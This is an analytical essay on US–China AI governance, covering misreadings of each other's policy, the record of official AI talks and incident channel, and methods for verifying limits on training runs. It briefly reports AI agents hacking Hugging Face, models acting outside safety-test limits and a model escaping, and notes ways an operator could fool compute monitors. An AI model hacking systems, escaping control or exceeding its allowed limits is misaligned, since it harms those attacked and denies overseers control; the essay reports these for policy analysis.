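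But much of this evidence is from 2025 or earlier, and Chinese companies have changed since then. American Affairs noted that some Chinese researchers, especially at start-ups, shared the American view that building ever larger models leads to AGI. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, the leaders of Chinese laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself. The company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". He suspects that Chinese companies now believe in AGI, though not yet in AI far beyond human ability. The claim that China isn't racing to AGI was a reasonable summary of government policy in 2025, but it may already be wrong about some Chinese companies.

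The idea that China follows one central AI plan is less accurate. China has national AI plans, and Lu describes the state as an "overall coordinator", but he says its role is to provide computing power and opportunities for many technical approaches instead of betting on one. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders saw the economy and China's technical position. American officials who expect Beijing to carry out a fixed plan will underestimate how much its policy can change.

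Some Americans also overestimated Chinese spending in the past, suggesting that the government spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research and development. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated that it had spent a few billion in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure, but were more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions. Their estimate left out private investment and is much too old to show what China spends now. But the episode shows that a false number about a rival's AI programme can circulate in Washington before anyone checks it.

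### How Chinese observers read American governance

Many Chinese commentators see American talk of AI safety as a way to contain China. They had good evidence for this in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

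The day after the essay appeared, President Trump gave these commentators more evidence when he said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. Chen (2026) quotes the remark in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper.

China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering". In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) trace the phrase "Cold War script" to the Global Times, although Stan's headline attributes it to "Beijing". The difference is small because the state runs the newspaper, but an editorial is not a government's answer to a proposal. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official attacks dealt overwhelmingly with Amodei's comments about China and only lightly with slowing down.

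Not everyone in the American debate over slowing AI development aims to contain China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that Chinese experts see this aim on both sides. Yet more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had said that summer that safety might require deliberately slowing development. Their statement and similar ones got some coverage in China but no official response. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed any moratorium. He and Amodei both want America to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether AI companies should slow down, the question that matters most for an agreement on safety.

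Outside the government, Chinese reactions were milder. Sheehan and Zhuang describe much of the technology and policy community as sceptical about Amodei's motives or about whether a slowdown could work. Some influential policy experts privately expressed interest to them in a slowdown as one response to growing risks. Americans who took the official reaction as China's final position would have missed this interest.

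Some Chinese accounts also do not clearly distinguish American companies from the American state. President Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure in January 2025, a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a private investment venture, at Trump's White House. Yet Lu writes that Stargate was the order's cornerstone. Lu also dates America's systematic preparation for AGI to a 2016 Obama administration report, which said that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. Americans who treat China's 2017 plan as the start of a race to AGI make much the same mistake.

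Lu acknowledges that a handful of companies do most of the technical work in the United States while the government plans, funds research and regulates. But he describes an American strategy with AGI as its final goal, which suggests more coordination than there has been between competing companies or between administrations that disagreed about AI.

His account of American policy covers only federal measures and omits California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A Chinese reader who knew only about federal policy could conclude that America had almost stopped regulating advanced AI. One essay about AGI strategy can't show how common this omission is in China. Ding and his co-authors also left out state laws, because they compared only national documents.

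Chinese readers can also get too friendly a picture. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines how Chinese online media covered four well-known Western essays on advanced AI. The summaries presented the dangers as serious but often avoided sensitive subjects such as competition with China. One of the essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", argues for a vast government project to preserve American dominance. A reader who saw the warning but not that proposal would understand American fears of AI better than Global Times readers do, but American intentions less well.

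Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published Lu's essay, warns in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that governments in a crisis may mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack. Qi Haotian, who wrote the report's chapter on military AI, gives more weight to conflicting interests than to misreadings. He argues that the military competition is more than a security dilemma, because both countries want to use AI to shift the balance of power in their own favour. If he is right, Chinese and American officials could understand each other's rules perfectly and still have good reason to fear each other's plans.

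## The record of US–China talks on AI safety

The American and Chinese governments have held two known rounds of official talks devoted to AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Their leaders have also discussed AI at at least five summits since November 2023. Neither government has accepted a binding limit on its most capable models at any of these meetings.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

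Two weeks after both countries joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) considered this a modest result, because neither side had made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

The Geneva talks went poorly. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a 2026 news report, adds that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls.

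According to Malay Mail (2026), Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that November that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a broader promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The narrower version would still let both militaries use AI to detect an attack or plan a response. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the Geneva dialogue modest.

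Little more happened until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He said afterwards that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). Asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails". Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

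The first session of the US–China dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade negotiations led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that their summit produced no major breakthroughs.

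The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

### Two versions of each agreement

The two governments usually publish separate accounts of what they have agreed, and the accounts differ.

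| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Government talks to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety | AI listed with counter-narcotics and other subjects for cooperation |
| September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting next "by November" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next "in November" |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in any major military action | Guarding against AI "safety risks" and keeping AI under human control |

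The two governments also differ over the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said in September that both sides had agreed to use his term. But ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one refers only to "AI". Xinhua's Korean-language report on the Shenzhen meeting says Trump proposed cooperation on "SI", farm goods and energy, while Xi spoke of "AI". Beijing apparently treats the new name as Trump's own.

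A literal reader of the American text might think the incident channel covers only AI far more capable than people, not today's models, including the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July. Negotiators who had met in person probably wouldn't make that mistake. But Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, so the officials who run it will have to decide what it covers.

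*Anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, again caused confusion in translation after the talks in Shenzhen. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, Xi wants the two countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. Xinhua's Korean version of the same sentence, published the same evening, uses *boan*, a word for security. Both words presumably translate *anquan*.

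The accounts of what the leaders said about military AI could matter more. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called this agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark that AI should always remain under human control. The two versions are compatible, but a Chinese official could later deny that Xi had promised anything specific about the military.

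Most of these differences seem to come from governments writing for audiences at home. They don't show that either side misunderstood the other during the talks, though vague wording makes later misunderstandings more likely.

### Whether the November dialogue met

Both governments had said the dialogue would meet again by the end of November. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

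There doesn't seem to be a public report of a separate session in November. Neither Bessent's reported comments after the summit nor Xinhua's account of it mentions one. Officials may have met without announcing it, or counted the leaders' conversation as the next round. By early December, there was no public explanation of how the incident channel would work. The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and they are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

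### What the order of events suggests

If misperception is the main obstacle to cooperation, progress should come after each side gets better information about the other. If the main obstacle is conflicting interests, progress should come when the two sides have something to trade or face a danger that both want to avoid.

Better information doesn't seem to explain well why official talks resumed when they did. By mid-2026, American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI and national security in a regular Track 2 dialogue for about seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). English translations of Chinese AI policy had been available for even longer. Both sources existed during the long gap in official talks after 2024, and neither improved suddenly before the talks resumed.

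Shared danger fits the events of 2026 much better. Anthropic released its Mythos model in April. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern at high levels in both countries. Trump and Xi discussed AI the next month, and the Hugging Face attack followed in July. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists other models that acted outside the limits of safety tests that summer, including Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Beijing therefore had a Chinese example to worry about before the September talks.

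The record also shows signs of bargaining. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed the September AI talks under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The Chinese list of results from the Washington summit, published in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), places AI between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, and also includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. Nearly every official step on AI since 2023 came at a leaders' summit or trade round, or followed directly from one. This timing is weaker evidence of bargaining than it seems, because governments like to save announcements for summits whatever made the agreement possible.

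Neither explanation fits the 2024 talks as well. They took place before Mythos and the incidents of 2026, so governments evidently don't need a recent scare to meet. The Peru agreement came six months after officials talked in Geneva, the order the misperception account predicts. However, neither country had much to gain from letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons, so they may have needed little new understanding to agree.

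### The case that interests matter more

Washington wants to stay ahead in AI and Beijing wants to catch up, however well each understands the other's rules.

This conflict is clearest over chips, which companies need in large numbers to train and run advanced models. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence, but nothing more powerful. Seeing China as a serious competitor is enough reason for American officials to want these limits, even if they understand how China governs AI.

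The chip controls may also make safety talks harder. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, who argues that Washington will find technical dialogue harder if it publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. This would offer Beijing a concession rather than a better explanation of American policy. Washington has since tightened the controls, yet the leaders still met and discussed AI. The controls evidently don't prevent talks, but they could prevent a more demanding agreement.

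Accusations of theft add to the conflict. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their own models on the output of American ones (distillation). According to Lim and Kok, the agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China called the accusation "groundless". American distrust on this point may be a misperception only if the agencies are wrong, and even then American companies would want to stop competitors from copying their models cheaply.

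Trump also opposes strong regulation of AI at home. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and on the day of the Shenzhen summit he said he would not allow strong rules meant to "control and suppress" the technology. He has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he believes this, he may prefer winning the race to mutual restraint, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game.

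Trump has publicly rejected AI guardrails, but his administration reviews advanced models before their release, under a system that the German Marshall Fund describes as "voluntary" in name only. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts the official talks with Trump's public stance. Trump may object mainly to rules that would slow American companies, in which case he could still accept an incident channel.

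China has its own reasons to avoid a demanding agreement. It has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, and a freeze on AI development now would leave the United States ahead. Xi also risks little by calling for safeguards while Trump is unlikely to accept them. His words in Washington and Shenzhen are therefore weak evidence of what limits China would accept on its own companies.

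Even if both governments were willing to cooperate, they would have to deal with the companies developing AI. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that competing private companies drive AI development in the United States, so any effort to reduce the risks has to involve companies as well as officials. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked private-sector involvement and would do little to reduce competition.

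The talks can serve competing interests. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, argued at an event in July that they help Washington see where Chinese AI is going. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who read her comments would have some reason to be careful about what to reveal.

Countries with conflicting interests can still reach some agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while competing almost everywhere else. Bessent made a similar distinction after Shenzhen, saying that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" but that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because of "dangerous" Chinese models. Conflicting interests therefore better explain why the agreements so far have been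 shallow than why there have been any.

### Signs of misperception in the same record

The best evidence that suspicion has obstructed the talks comes from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, he says the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". If the Chinese delegates in Geneva dismissed a sincere warning about loss of control because they suspected the motive behind it, a misperception deprived both countries of a useful conversation.

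However, Sullivan is an American describing what Chinese officials think, and he has an interest in blaming them for a disappointing meeting. Their suspicion was also partly reasonable, because the US was restricting China's access to the chips it needed to build advanced AI while proposing talks on AI risk. Beijing could be right that Washington wanted to slow it down and still misjudge a particular proposal. Despite the suspicion, Xi accepted the nuclear agreement six months later.

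Bessent has made misunderstanding a concern of official policy. In his 10 November speech, he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but didn't explain whether he meant political systems or AI systems. He also said that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". He seems to think that misunderstanding and conflicting interests both matter, which is more sensible than blaming only one.

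The incident channel addresses a narrow kind of misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a badly configured test, Beijing might take the break-in for an attack unless Washington called. Acemoglu and Wolitzky modelled this kind of false alarm, and a call could show both sides that a misreading had happened. But the channel would help only if someone answered. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

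The official statements and press reports on the talks don't mention social credit. The misreadings that come up in them concern motives, military intentions and particular incidents.

### Why the talks resumed in 2026

In 2026, most Americans still didn't view China favourably, although opinion had improved since 2023. American officials accused Chinese companies of theft less than two weeks before the September talks. The opening therefore probably didn't come from a change in how each side saw the other's system of government, though the improvement in public opinion may have made it easier for Trump to host Xi.

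The incidents of 2026 probably did more, because they made the danger look real without requiring anyone to improve their opinion of a rival. An official who distrusts Beijing can still want a warning when a Chinese model escapes. The two governments also share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities away from small groups. Tsinghua CISS argues that neither country would benefit if AI gave individuals capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had.

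In Geneva, Chinese delegates reportedly treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry. Two years later, their government agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. China had mainly changed its view of the technology, rather than corrected a false belief about America. Anyone who wants to speed up cooperation might therefore get further by giving both governments good evidence about what advanced models can do.

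The general improvement in relations is another possible explanation for the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi held three summits in seven months and made progress on tariffs, drugs and military communication as well as AI. They might have added an AI dialogue even if no model had escaped. China's progress in AI may have contributed too, since Berkowitz describes the September deal as an acknowledgement that the two countries are serious competitors.

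Researchers can't separate these causes using one pair of states and about half a dozen meetings. Between Geneva and New York, the American president changed, the two countries fought a trade war and agreed to a truce, and AI models became far more capable. It would help to compare another pair of rivals that misread each other as badly but had fewer conflicting interests, but no such pair exists at the frontier of AI. The public record also leaves out most of what officials told each other, so historians may give a different answer once they can read the briefing papers.

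### Attempts to correct the misreadings

The Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is the longest-running of the main efforts. Tsinghua CISS argues that such dialogues keep communication going and build expert consensus that can "eventually" support official talks. In the *From Geneva* episode, R. David Edelman, an American participant, and Ryan Hass of Brookings discuss the importance of sustained dialogue. These claims are reasonable, but they come from people who have worked on the dialogue for years and are likely to value it, and they don't show that any official changed his mind.

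The dialogue's glossaries of AI terms allow a slightly better test, because their effects might show up in official texts. Before the September talks, Triolo predicted that negotiators would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Although the glossaries were already available, the governments ended up with two names for the technology, no definition of "minimum guardrails", and an incident channel with no public definition of an incident.

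There is no public sign that the glossaries influenced the agreements. This isn't enough to call them a failure, because officials may have used them in private, and no glossary could have stopped Trump from renaming AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests why they might still be needed. It argues that each government needs institutions that can speak the same language, evaluate models and agree on thresholds of risk, and estimates that this will take at least one to two years.

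The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later, Chinese officials in Geneva reportedly dismissed similar concerns. Those officials either did not know about the scientists' agreement or were not persuaded by it.

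Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control is poor evidence that the scientists' dialogues changed Chinese policy, because the Chinese government had used nearly the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the month the dialogues began. The dialogues may have had more influence inside the laboratories. Another essay from Tsinghua CISS argues that the leaders of AI companies in both countries are starting to agree on the importance of safety, and cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. It doesn't show that dialogue caused this agreement, and both men could have learned about the risks from their own models.

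The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) reports that participants in an October 2025 US–China dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI poses systemic risks no country can address alone. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the last day of the dialogue, so its consensus is very unlikely to have led to their meeting.

Translation projects are cheaper and reach more people. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, has published English versions of many Chinese AI documents. Researchers can use these to check claims about Chinese policy, as Ding and his co-authors did using the original Chinese texts. But a translation can help only officials who read it, and no public measure of how many do seems to exist.

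Researchers could get better evidence by interviewing the negotiators, starting with the Americans who went to Geneva. They could ask what the negotiators had believed about Chinese AI policy, what they had read and whether anything had changed their position. They could also compare drafts of the rules for the incident channel with the experts' glossaries. If the drafts used the glossaries' definitions, that would be the first clear trace of Track 2 work in an official US–China arrangement on AI.

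## Verification between governments that misread each other

Nobody can verify the "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen, because neither leader has said what would break them. Governments can check a promise only if keeping or breaking it leaves evidence. An inspector can count computer chips, for example, but can't measure a government's wish to keep AI under human control. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore leaves out agreements that are only about beliefs or intentions.

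### From a promise to a checkable claim

A limit on training runs is easier to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the research group MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of these runs. Verification is central to their plan because the parties don't trust each other.

Suppose the two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They would first have to define which operations count, such as whether later fine-tuning does. Each government would then be making three claims:

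- it has declared every data centre with more than an agreed number of AI chips;
- the chips at those sites did only the work it declared;
- no training run went over the limit, even if it used several sites.

If a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to reach the limit, and 100,000 chips need about 29. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has knows how soon it could reach the limit. But ten sites with 10,000 chips each could reach it in about 29 days by training one model together. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors must check whether runs in different places belong to the same model. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, which would let a state build a more dangerous model without exceeding the limit.

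Governments could choose to verify other claims, such as that a data centre is running a model that passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data (Amodo, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*). Amodo, which is building verification tools, wants companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, discusses a simpler rule under which monitored chips may run permitted models but not train new ones. She writes that a cap on training is arguably harder to check but would let some training continue.

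### Inspectors, proofs and sensors

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by 12 Western and Chinese researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ding and Lu Chuanying. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary and say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

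Oversight relies mainly on people and institutions. To check a training limit, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips, read records and interview engineers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends protecting whistleblowers and warns that companies' own reports don't replace outside checks. Satellites and intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training or secret data centres. Some of these methods need little or no access to the suspected country.

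Companies can withhold their data and their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from inspectors, but the inspectors will still see the buildings, the hardware and some of the security arrangements. Governments could start this kind of inspection soonest. Harack and colleagues think schemes based on personnel are comparatively quick to set up but not reliable enough to support an agreement on their own.

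It is much easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than to check what it is computing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the blogger David (in Somerville), who says he isn't an expert, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools for checking workloads, the data centres could run again.

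Proof-based verification uses cryptography to let a developer prove statements about a file without showing it to anyone. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the file. The string doesn't reveal the file, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the file. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an output, that each training step used the committed data and weights, or that the training had some property, such as reaching a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose.

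In another method, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and a verifier replays a few segments of the training and compares the results with the snapshots. If 5 percent of the segments are falsely recorded and the verifier replays 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. The developer has to commit to the records before learning which segments the verifier will choose, because otherwise it could correct only those.

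Verification by proof keeps more information secret than the other approaches, but it isn't ready for use in a treaty. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system for proving which model produced a response, and suggests that such proofs could help check rules on the pace of AI development. Proving facts about training is harder, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it still requires research and development. Even a perfect proof about a declared run wouldn't rule out an undeclared run by the same developer elsewhere.

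Infrastructure-based verification puts monitoring equipment in or around the data centre. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, devices copy the traffic between computers, and an isolated system examines a random sample of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar device, which would capture the traffic of declared computers but not detect undeclared ones.

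A chip's electricity use can also reveal AI training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into an AI chip and trained a detector to recognize permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, after a median of three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the "permitted" sample, the detector can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) also found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation a cheating operator could hide.

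Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design and install equipment outside the chips with perhaps several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years and might need help from Nvidia and Huawei. A rival would also have trouble trusting those features, because nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Harack and colleagues propose keeping the recorded data secret by using a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. The inspected country would send its real code and data there in encrypted form. The centre would confirm that they match the earlier commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The designers still have to work out how to protect the centre from the two countries that own it.

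### Which agreements governments could verify

Harack and colleagues also judged how well governments could verify different agreements, both now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | If governments began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
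| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Political limits arise because a country that gives away chips or knowledge has to accept some risk of misuse. A limit on training belongs with the rules on data centres, so by this estimate it can't be verified now but could be in a few years. Rules on weapons are harder to verify, because weapons move around and armies won't let rivals examine them closely.

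These are expert judgements based on published research and conversations, and nobody has tested a full system between two hostile states. The Oxford team tried to be cautious, for example by assuming that armed forces would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work. But their five-year estimate applies only if governments make a serious effort, and they say that without political will most AI computations will stay unverifiable.

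### Whether good checks make perceptions irrelevant

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact can work without trust. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She thinks it is enough to make cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences so severe, that governments are better off keeping the agreement. The worked example of two racing governments partly supports her argument, because a high enough chance of catching a breach made restraint worthwhile even for an official who misjudged his rival.

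The size of this effect depends on how accurate the checks are. Suppose one American official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that China is secretly exceeding the training limit, and a colleague thinks the chance is 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, their estimates after a check should be as follows.

| Result | Official who started at 5% | Official who started at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from a check that is wrong 0.1% of the time | 98% | Over 99% |
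| Alarm from a check that is wrong 5% of the time | 50% | 93% |
| No alarm from a check that is wrong 5% of the time | 0.3% | 3% |
| No alarm from the same check, if a cheat can fake a clean result half the time | 3% | 26% |

If the check is extremely accurate, the officials' earlier opinions barely matter, so Wagman would be right. If it is wrong one time in twenty, one official would think an alarm had even odds of being correct, while the other would be nearly certain it was. If they think China can stage an inspection, a clean result does little to reassure the more suspicious official, even if the inspection was honest (last row).

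Real monitors will also raise false alarms. Kimpson's detector raised one during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if every chip in a data centre of 10,000 raised false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. They could combine readings or make the detector less sensitive, at the risk of missing some real training. Someone would still have to decide which alarms to take up with the other government.

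Perceptions also affect whether verification talks start. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. The former diplomat Kimmel wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, before the September talks, that Washington was unsure of China's aims, while Chinese state media accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a blockade. Governments that think this way would have to pay for monitoring equipment before they could use it to check whether they were right.

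*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests, as a partial solution, building an incomplete verification system early and closing its gaps once there is political will. An incomplete system costs less than a full one, so even a fairly suspicious government might agree to it.

The two sides may not believe the same evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, wants to build verification before trust, but she admits that rivalry makes the same facts look different from each capital. Beijing can't separate a safety-testing system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Washington gets little reassurance from a Chinese pledge that no outsider can check. Dong expects disputes over red lines and the origin of test data to continue whatever the technology.

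Even perfect sensors would show only what a computer did. They could prove that a data centre in Guizhou broke a training limit, but not whether the Chinese government ordered the violation, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. False beliefs about how China is governed can do the most damage here, because foreign officials will use those beliefs to infer the motive.

### The price of being inspected

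The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an inspection that reveals enough to verify an agreement may also reveal enough to harm the country that allows it. They found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power competition before the Second World War and in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to fear inspections, since American intelligence used the United Nations inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

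If, on a scale of openness from 0 to 10, Washington needs at least a 4 to detect a breach and Beijing becomes vulnerable above 6, they can agree on anything from 4 to 6. Suspicion narrows this range from both ends. If Washington thinks Beijing is good at cheating, it may insist on 7, and if Beijing thinks the inspectors are spies, it may refuse anything above 3. No agreement is then possible, although the technology and the real dangers haven't changed.

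Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that inspectors in an AI data centre could learn about its hardware, the weaknesses of that hardware and its security systems. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that experts in unofficial dialogues could also disclose their country's capabilities by accident. Armed forces may use the same data centres as companies, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment.

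Cryptography may make the trade-off less severe. An article in Lawfare argues that private computation would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. One side runs agreed code on its own data, and the other sees only the result but can be sure that the first side used the right code and data. On the scale, Washington might need only a 2. Harack and colleagues are more cautious and say that no real system will protect secrets perfectly.

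Each side also has to trust the equipment. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival who helps design a verification tool could hide a backdoor in it and later pretend to comply. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, dealt with a similar worry by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution and letting the observed country inspect the aircraft before takeoff.

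Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of joint technical work. They asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged the least difficult areas to be verification research and the writing of shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Verification research mostly confirms claims that both sides already know about, and protocols mostly write down existing knowledge.

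Shared infrastructure and safety tests looked riskier because a rival can use shared computing power for other purposes, and methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities can also make the model better. Bucknall and colleagues don't say that rivals should avoid these areas, and some of the work, such as testing for biased answers, is fairly harmless.

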